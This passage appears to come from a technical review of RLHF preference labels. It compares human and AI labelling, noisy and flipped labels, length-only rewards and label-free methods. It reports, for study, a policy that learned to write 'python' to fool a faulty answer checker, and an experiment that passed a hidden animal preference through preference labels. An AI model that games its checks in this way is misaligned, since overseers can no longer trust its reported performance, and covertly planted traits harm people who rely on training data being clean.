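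Sharma and colleagues suggest one reason imitation works so well. They simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, in which a strong teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and a weak student's on the 40th. Copying the teacher gave better results than learning from preferences over the student's own answers, because the student rarely produced an answer good enough to reinforce. This reason applies less to the main experiments, because every pair in them included an answer from the teacher.

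Switching the starting model changed the win rate by 23.5 points, while switching the source of the answers changed it by 2.6. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% after training on preferences over its own answers and 68.5% after training on preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

Sharma and colleagues advise against concluding that better demonstrations would also make human comparisons unnecessary in RLHF. People asked to write thousands of answers get tired or don't know enough, but they can still recognise a detailed answer that they wouldn't have written. If so, human comparisons provide information that human demonstrations don't. This advantage largely disappears when a capable model such as GPT-4 provides both the demonstrations and the comparisons, because it writes a long, careful answer as readily as a short one.

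### Human and synthetic datasets

Developers choose between existing datasets more often than they relabel one. Ivison and colleagues trained TÜLU 2 13B with DPO on six human-labelled datasets, five that they class as synthetic, and two built from votes on web forums. The SFT model's average score was 56.8.

| Preference data | Source | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 |
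| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 |

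The synthetic datasets average 58.3 and the human ones 55.9. Excluding the two Chatbot Arena datasets raises the human average to 57.3, which closes more than half of the gap. Differences in prompts and answers could explain the remaining one-point gap.

The two AlpacaFarm datasets come closest to a fair comparison because they are from the same project. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.7 points higher than the one trained on human labels, but it had twice as many labels. More importantly, neither dataset changed the score much. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels finished 0.1 points above the SFT model, and the one trained on human labels finished 0.6 below it. With effects this small, the two label sources would look interchangeable even if their quality differed.

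HelpSteer is better evidence for the value of human labels. It produced almost the same average score as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many examples. Like UltraFeedback, the best synthetic dataset, it has a separate score for each quality of a response. The labelling task may matter as much as whether a person does the labelling.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

Another option is to have a model label the easy pairs and people label the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried this at Microsoft in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback). GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label.

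The researchers kept GPT-4o's label where the reward model strongly agreed with it and reversed the label where the reward model strongly disagreed. They replaced GPT-4o's labels with human ones for a batch of the doubtful pairs in between. They then trained the next reward model on the trusted labels and several copies of each human label, and repeated the process. They ran these rounds on a quarter of the data, then used the last reward model to relabel the whole dataset.

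They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts for each dataset:

| Labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
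| All human labels, after corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the effort, but some of the "human" labels in that comparison had been changed. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's ranking, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. RLTHF took its human labels from this corrected set. Each of those labels could therefore contain information from the whole human dataset, so the 6% to 7% understates how much human labelling the method used. A company that collected that many fresh labels might do worse.

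The original human labels are a fairer comparison for GPT-4o's labels. The win rate with the human labels was 1.8 points higher on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points higher on summaries, and each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8. Reversing a quarter of the human labels in HH-RLHF made a larger difference than replacing them with GPT-4o's, raising the win rate by 4.7 points.

Choosing which examples humans labeled did seem to matter. With the same number of human labels, RLTHF beat random selection by 5.6 points on HH-RLHF and 2.5 on summaries. Retraining without human labels achieved almost nothing. In a test that started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of it raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels it reached 87.7%, though accuracy here means agreement with the corrected set.

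### Labels that a model finds for itself

GPT-4o had already learned from human feedback, so its labels may reflect people's earlier choices. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using models that had only been pretrained. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together.

Their own example has four claims:

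1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Each claim can be true or false, which gives 16 possible sets of labels. ICM scores a set $D$ partly by its mutual predictability. It hides one label at a time, shows the model the other labelled claims, and checks how probable the model finds the hidden label:

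$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

Suppose claims 2 and 4 are true and the others are false. A model that sees any three of these labels can infer that the examples are about ordinary harmlessness, and will confidently predict the fourth. If claims 2 and 3 are true instead, honesty is good but so is cheating on tests, and the labels are harder to predict from one another.

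Predictability has an obvious loophole. If every claim is true, the model only has to repeat "true". ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The penalty alone may be too weak to prevent the model from labeling all four "true". Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the sensible set and 0.95 in the all-true set. Then $\mathcal{P}$ is $4\log 0.9$, or about −0.42, for the sensible set and about −0.21 for the all-true set. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, which gives the sensible set a score of about −21. The all-true set gets about −10, minus 4 for its two contradictions (the formula counts each twice), or about −14. Because a contradictory set can score higher in this way, ICM also repairs contradictions directly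 during the search.

Real datasets have far too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so the search goes one label at a time:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keep the one that scores best.
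4. Accept the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, accept it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, returning to old examples as well as new ones, so that early mistakes can be undone.

Accepting a few bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. Researchers still wrote the claims, the word "harmless" and the rule about contradictions.

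### How good are these labels?

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on different labels for the same examples and measured the models' accuracy on new examples. For the maths and truthfulness tasks, the reference labels were the benchmarks' correct answers. For Alpaca, which asks which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, each reference label was one human annotator's choice.

| Training labels | Maths solutions (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Preferences (Alpaca) |
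|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| The model's own labels (ICM) | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

On Alpaca, training on the model's own labels predicted human preferences better than training on human labels. Each training example had one person's label, while the test used the majority choice of four people. A single annotator can be inconsistent or have unusual preferences, and a pretrained model may be closer to the typical opinion. Several human labels for each training example might have closed the gap. The lead is also only 2.5 points on a test of 933 examples, where each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

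The accuracy of ICM's labels does not fully explain why they work. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had its mistakes placed at random, and Llama learned less from it on every task they tried. ICM's mistakes fit what the model had already learned about the task, which probably makes the whole set easier to learn. Two label sources can therefore agree with people equally often and still produce models that perform differently.

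ICM can bring out a concept the model already associates with the question, but it can't discover an arbitrary preference, which a person has to specify. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used Llama to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance.

### An assistant without human preference labels

The largest test used Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of answers and trained one reward model on ICM's labels and another on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. Thousands of full conversations don't fit into one prompt, so they adapted ICM by splitting the pairs into groups, fine-tuning the model on the labels for all but one group, and having it relabel the group left out. They then trained an assistant with each reward model for 250,000 episodes.

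The assistant trained without human labels scored about the same on average as the one trained with them. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. It also reached the same chat scores in roughly two-fifths of the time.

A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did all the scoring. It is stronger than either of the two models being tested, but its scores are still predictions of quality. An assistant whose answers one Claude model rates highly may have an advantage when another Claude model scores it, whether or not people would prefer its answers.

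The reward models were less evenly matched. On RewardBench, the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored higher on average than the one trained on ICM labels. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult parts, one on chat and one on maths, where it reached 66% while most of the other reward models did little better than guessing. When trained on only 512 human labels, Sonnet scored 6 points lower than an ICM model trained on 5,000 pairs. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ICM model scored slightly higher even when both kinds of model were trained on 5,000 labels. Good human labels therefore still improved the stronger model's performance on hard questions beyond what its own labels could achieve.

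Some newer methods produce a reward without asking a model for a judgement. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes training a reward model on ordinary web text, where the real continuation of a passage counts as the preferred answer and a continuation from elsewhere in the batch as the rejected one. The study extends the idea to models that process images, and finds that training on these pairs improves them more than training on the same number from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset. The researchers still used one labelled benchmark to decide which layer of the model to read. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) computes the reward directly from the probabilities that another model assigns to the policy's tokens.

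### Moral judgements

The case for human labels seems stronger for moral questions than for maths problems, which have right answers, or for helpfulness, which is fairly uncontroversial. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to two collections of moral judgements, Norm Bank and ETHICS. A typical Norm Bank claim is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice.

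ICM's labels matched human labels on at least 81% of the Norm Bank sample for all four models in the study. For three of the models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels. However, the comparison changed the type of model as well as the labels. Alizadeh and colleagues describe training chat models on the human labels and pretrained models on ICM's.

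ICM's results on ETHICS depended on the kind of question. It raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 67% to 96% on questions about everyday right and wrong, but only from 49% to 60% on questions labelled utilitarian, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama improved only from 76% to 82% on the utilitarian questions.

The cases in these collections are also easier than moral disagreements in general. ETHICS leaves out ambiguous cases and keeps those on which, for example, four out of five annotators agreed. A model trained on a great deal of human writing should predict a consensus well. The sun poems suggest that it would do badly at predicting an unusual view held by one person or a small group, and on moral questions those are often the views that most need to be heard.

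Alizadeh and colleagues also trained reward models on about 199,000 Norm Bank examples. ICM labelled 4,000 of them, and a first reward model labelled the rest. The final reward model agreed with people 71% to 75% of the time, about as often as one trained on human labels. The policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained on human labels. Such a large win is odd when the two reward models are about equally good at predicting people's moral judgements, and it is more likely to reflect style or the judge's taste than better morals.

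### What else a label can carry

AI labels that produce the same scores as human labels may still change a policy in ways those scores don't measure. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. They gave a student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, lists of numbers to continue and collected five continuations of each. Another copy of Qwen, told that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, judged the continuations. They then used its preferences as labels to train the student with DPO, on data that never mentioned an animal.

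For each continuation $c$ of a list $x$, the researchers computed how much more probable the instruction made it:

$$\Delta s = \log P(c \mid x, \text{loves cats}) - \log P(c \mid x, \text{neutral})$$

The continuation with the highest value became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest value the rejected answer. The researchers also trained a second student with all the labels reversed, then asked both students for their favourite animal in 50 versions of the question. When the target animal was the lion, the student trained on the normal labels gave it a higher probability than the other student did on 96% of the questions. The figure was 82% for cats but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

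The mathematics of DPO partly explains this. Apart from the factor $\beta$, $\Delta s$ is the reward that would turn a neutral Qwen into one that loves cats, and the student started as a neutral Qwen. Training on the labels therefore moves the student towards the cat-loving model's behaviour on number lists, and the student also picks up some of that model's love of cats.

Developers normally show the judge two answers and have it choose one, rather than computing labels this way. When Magistrali and colleagues did the same, the effect disappeared or reversed. For cats, the student trained on the reversed labels favoured the animal more on every question. Using a judge that was both fine-tuned to favour the animal and given the instruction raised the figure to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but left it at 2% for cats. There is good evidence that labels can pass on a hidden trait when the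 judge and student are the same model, but much weaker evidence that ordinary AI labelling does so reliably.

Even so, the experiment exposes a limit of the comparisons between human and AI labels. Two policies can win equally often for different reasons, and a test of Reddit summaries would not reveal a preference for lions. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries behind their 50% result, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind ranking of 70 examples was too small to confirm either pattern.

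## Experiments that weaken, corrupt or remove the training signal

Labels don't have to be very accurate to be useful. Lee and colleagues' weaker labeller agreed with people 63% of the time, yet judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model. Other experiments corrupt the labels on purpose or train on a reward unrelated to them. Training didn't need the labels' content to produce any gain that remains, and the size of any loss estimates what the labels were adding in that pipeline.

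### A reward for length alone

RLHF usually makes a model's answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of RLHF's benefit comes from this by training SFT versions of Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to questions. Stack's preferences come from upvotes on technical questions. In RLCD's dialogues, a model wrote both answers, one of them after an instruction to be unhelpful. PPO increased the average length of answers from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, by 27% on Stack and by 59% on RLCD.

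The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly $L$ tokens scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and kept the KL penalty. The table shows how often each kind of answer beat the SFT model's:

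| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Each figure comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance.

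The judge may simply have preferred long answers. To check this, the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and picked the longest (last row). On WebGPT, these answers were longer than those from the policy trained on length, averaging 141 tokens compared with 118, but they did worse. The same happened on RLCD, so on those two datasets training for length must have changed something besides length. On Stack, picking the longest answer worked almost as well as training for length.

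Singhal and colleagues suspect that a reward for length works because of the KL penalty. Padding and repetition are improbable under the reference model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model will tend to add detail. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew even longer and the win rates fell to near 50%. If this explanation is right, the reward relies on the SFT model's existing ability to write fuller answers, and some of the credit belongs to the training that produced that ability.

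"A Long Way to Go" also measured how much of the improvement in reward length couldn't explain. It sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the reward model's scores for the SFT and PPO answers within each bin. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average score by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bins, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. The share was 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is shaky because few SFT and PPO answers had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, more of them did, and the share rose to 15%.

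One reason not to conclude that human labels are worthless is that the judge was a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. Singhal and colleagues warn that this panel may have length biases of its own. Human judges might have noticed that one policy's extra text was more useful than the other's.

The labels also contain a preference for longer answers. Always picking the longer answer matches 55.7% of WebGPT's labels, while a reward model trained on those labels matched only 61.5%. When the researchers balanced the pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Either the WebGPT labels contained little information beyond length, or this reward model couldn't learn it. On Stack, however, training on balanced pairs produced a policy whose answers were shorter than the SFT model's, and the judge preferred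 them to the standard PPO policy's 57% of the time. The Stack labels therefore did contain useful information that the preference for length had obscured.

More recent gains are harder to attribute to length. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared optimisers on four models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate by 10 to 22 points. R-DPO, which penalises long answers during training, did about as well as DPO, and SimPO, which averages its reward over an answer's length, did 2 to 5 points better than DPO. But the preference labels came from UltraFeedback and weren't human, and the comparison didn't include a policy trained on length alone.

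### Reversing labels at random

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, weakened the labels more directly by reversing 20% or 40% of them in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and in a set of Reddit summaries. They trained policies with DPO, and separately trained reward models to choose the best of 20 answers from the SFT model. GPT-5 then compared the answers from both methods with the SFT model's ordinary answers.

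| Model and method | Data | None reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, DPO | Dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, DPO | Summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, best-of-20 | Dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, best-of-20 | Summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
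| Qwen 3 1.7B, best-of-20 | Dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, best-of-20 | Summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Every win rate falls as more labels become wrong, so the content of the labels matters. With 40% of the labels reversed, in addition to the original mistakes, Llama trained with DPO kept more than half of its lead on dialogue, but Qwen's reward model selected answers that GPT-5 judged worse than the SFT model's ordinary answers.

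A short calculation shows why training can survive so many errors. If people prefer the better answer with probability $p$, and researchers reverse a share $\eta$ of the labels at random, the better answer now wins with probability

$$(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

As long as $\eta$ is below a half, the answer that most people prefer still wins most of the comparisons. In the South African example, people chose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time, which is a reward gap of 1. Reversing 40% of the labels reduces this to about 55%, a gap of about 0.19. The reward model would still rank the answers correctly, but it would push the policy much more weakly. Since the ideal policy depends on the gap divided by $\beta$, a developer could offset this for this pair by multiplying $\beta$ by 0.19 as well. In practice, though, the reward model needs more labels to estimate a smaller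 gap.

Wang and colleagues flipped at most 40% of the labels. At 50%, the labels would contain no information, so a run at that level would have shown how much of DPO's gain comes from the labels and how much from training on these answers regardless of which is labelled better. The 4.5-point lead that Qwen kept on summaries could come from either.

### The loss can rescue bad labels

The same study also changed the loss and kept the corrupted labels. Write $\Delta$ for the margin by which the policy favours the labelled winner, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The ordinary loss pushes hardest on pairs where $\Delta$ is very negative, meaning that the policy strongly disagrees with the label. Many of those labels are the reversed ones, so the policy works hardest to learn the mistakes. Wang and colleagues used

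$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With $a = 0$ this is the ordinary DPO loss. With $a = 2/3$, the value for 40% noise, labels that are very unlikely under the policy have little effect on its training. At $\Delta = -5$, the gradient has size 0.993 under the ordinary loss and 0.003 under the new one. Developers don't know the true share of wrong labels, so they have to tune $a$, though the theory suggests that setting it too high is safe.

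With 40% of the dialogue labels reversed, the new loss raised Llama's win rate from 69.8% to 85.6%, slightly above the 85.4% that ordinary DPO reached with no labels reversed. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 56.1% to 77.2%, which was also higher than ordinary DPO with the original labels. The better loss therefore made up for reversing two-fifths of the labels, so clean labels would appear much more valuable in an experiment that used ordinary DPO than in one that used the new loss.

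### Errors with a pattern do more harm

Real labelling errors are often not random. People may consistently overrate long or flattering answers, for example. Cho and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. In one set of runs they reversed labels at random, and in the other they chose which to reverse by length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. They then measured how often the trained policy's implied reward picked the preferred answer in test pairs:

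| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of the labels by length did more damage than reversing 40% at random. In the second row, accuracy was higher at 20% and 30% than at 10%, so the 51.7% may be partly due to chance, but every figure for length-based errors is below every figure for random ones. The test measured how well the policy ranks stored answers, and Tang and colleagues found that policies that rank well don't necessarily write better answers.

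Random labeling errors tend to cancel out across many pairs, but errors with a pattern add up, and the model can learn the pattern as if it were something people wanted. Suppose the longer answer wins 56% of pairs, roughly as in WebGPT. Reversing 10% of all the labels at random lowers that to about 55%, so longer answers still win more often. If the same number of reversals all fall on pairs that the longer answer had won, the figure drops to 46%, and the data now favors shorter answers. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because they contain the same pattern of errors.

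Methods designed for noisy labels can make the effect of systematic errors worse. One such method, Dr.DPO, beat ordinary DPO at every level of random noise. But when 40% of labels were reversed by length, its accuracy was 44.9%, lower than DPO's 52.0% and worse than guessing.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or another model marks the policy's answers, usually to maths or coding problems. They surveyed 58 studies of mistakes in that marking. Suppose a checker rewards a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is then

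$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Reversing 40% of rewards gives a $J$ of 0.2, the same factor of $1-2\eta$ that applies to preference labels. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

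The worst results came from mistakes that a policy could learn to trigger. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write the word and solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The share of mistakes at the start of training therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage, because the policy can make a rare mistake common.

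A pattern isn't always harmful, though, since Llama learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate ones with random mistakes.

### Two weak answers can teach a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) weakened the answers rather than the labels, which the experiments above made worse. They hypothesize that a model can learn from a pair of answers that are both worse than its own, as long as one is reliably better than the other.

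The first experiment counted bold section headings, of which Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings cut this to 4.4. Training it instead with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, so that almost every word became a heading. The model learned to write more headings even though every training example had fewer than it already wrote. Reversing the labels cut the number to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the number barely changed, at 6.1, as expected from labels with no information about headings.

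The larger test used Tülu 3, whose developers had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them, which cost around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but used answers from two small Qwen models, always labelling the larger one's answer as better. They then trained with DPO and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks:

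| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the SFT model, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version averages 45.8. The labels rest only on the assumption that the larger model usually writes the better answer, and nobody judged the individual pairs. When GPT-4o labeled the same answers, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and the policy trained on its labels averaged 62.9.

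The length experiment suggested that the labels' content is unimportant, but this one doesn't. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2 instead. The labels have to favor the better answers on average, but ensuring this takes little human effort when one model is clearly better than another.

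This result still depends on a lot of earlier supervision. The SFT model had already learned from answers written by people and by GPT-4o, and the small Qwen models had also been instruction-trained. The SFT model's earlier training also helps explain why training it to imitate a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers improved it less than preference training on the small models' answers. A wide gap in quality between the paired answers isn't always available either. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved with the gap up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse than the SFT model.

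### Why the difference points the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, where a model is a list of weights that defines a direction in space. The closer that direction is to the true one, the more accurate the model. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, respectively, make with the true direction, so that a perfect model has a cosine of 1.

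Suppose the student's direction has a component of 0.8 towards the truth, the better teacher's has $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and the worse teacher's has $\alpha_r = 0.3$. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student towards a worse direction than its own. Preference training instead pushes the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. This difference has a component of $\alpha_c - \alpha_r = 0.2$ towards the truth, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student.

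The difference also contains both teachers' errors. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$$

where $e_0$ is the student's error and $e_\Delta$ is the error in the difference between the teachers. The product $\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$ is large when the two errors point the same way. In the example the left side is 0.072. If the errors are unrelated and the models have 10,000 weights, the right side will typically be only about 0.006 in size, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The student then improves, as long as training stops before it absorbs too much of the teachers' errors.

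The assumption that the errors are "unrelated" is weak because language models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes. If the teachers' preferences favour a mistake that the student already makes, the right side can be large and training can make the student worse.

### Most of the signal is in the first half

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, kept the preference labels but cut off the ends of the answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the Skywork preference data. Training on full answers raised the model's length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%, and training on only the first 40% of each answer raised it by the same amount. The win rate was 23.5% with the first 33% of each answer, and there was no gain with the first 25%.

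The results were similar for reward models and for a dataset of answers that people had written and judged. A reward model trained on 40% of each Skywork answer scored 76.4% overall on RewardBench, compared with 75.9% for one trained on full answers. But training on partial answers lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%.

These experiments show that DPO and reward models hardly used the second half of each answer. If a labeller rejected an answer because of a mistake in its last paragraph, that reason probably had little effect on the policy. The results don't show that labellers could have stopped reading halfway, because whoever chose the winners saw complete answers, and good answers may tend to start well. The cuts also kept a fixed percentage of each answer, so the longer answer in a pair stayed longer and the models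 could still learn from length.

### When the demonstrations are unreliable too

Most of these studies start from a decent SFT model. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tests what happens when that model has also learned from bad demonstrations, as it might if people were supervising tasks too hard for them. Ye and colleagues used a small language model to write the demonstrations and another version of it to judge the comparisons, then trained larger models on maths problems, database queries and safe instruction following.

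SFT still worked fairly well, and the larger models outperformed the small one they had imitated. Further training with DPO added little or nothing, and sometimes made them worse. To find out why, Ye and colleagues replaced the small model's comparisons on the maths problems with perfectly accurate ones. DPO then improved the same SFT model, so the bad demonstrations alone had not made DPO ineffective.

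The KL penalty explains part of the problem. A low $\beta$ worked best when the comparisons were accurate, because it let the policy move far from the errors it had learned in SFT. When the comparisons were unreliable, the policy learned the judge's mistakes at a low $\beta$ and improved only at a high $\beta$, which also kept it close to its SFT errors.

This seems to contradict the success with small Qwen models. A likely reason is that the judge here was built on the same small model that wrote the demonstrations, so it probably shared many of the errors that the larger model had learned from those demonstrations. The logistic regression argument fails when errors are shared in this way. The answers in each pair also came from the policy itself, so they lacked the reliable difference in quality that exists between answers from a larger and a smaller Qwen.

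Ye and colleagues found a better use for the same kind of comparison. Their method, iterative label refinement, corrects the demonstrations instead of training on the preferences:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, which it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
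4. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Fine-tune a fresh model on the updated demonstrations, and repeat.

Using the judge's comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace, then training afresh on the revised set, beat DPO in all four simulated settings. Starting afresh each time lets the model change a great deal without building on the previous model's errors. Replacing demonstrations without asking the judge made the results worse, so the comparisons helped here even though they were too unreliable for DPO.

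A smaller study used paid workers, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped wood, and another worker accepted the model's correction. Label refinement again did better than DPO in training Llama 3 70B. However, DPO did improve on the SFT model this time before levelling off, more like in the simulations with accurate comparisons. Even in a hurry, people seem to have judged responses to ordinary instructions fairly well. DPO's total failure was therefore shown only with a small model's judgements, and it is still unknown whether people's judgements would fail in the same way on harder tasks.

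### Random rewards in mathematics

In the most extreme experiment, Shao and colleagues in 2025 trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with random rewards, so wrong answers were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when only correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

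Random rewards have had a net effect in GRPO training, even though their updates should cancel out on average. When a coin toss decides each reward, an answer is as likely to score above its group's average as below it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the effect.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how much one update can change the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one update, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Over many random updates, this could favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which works well on these problems.

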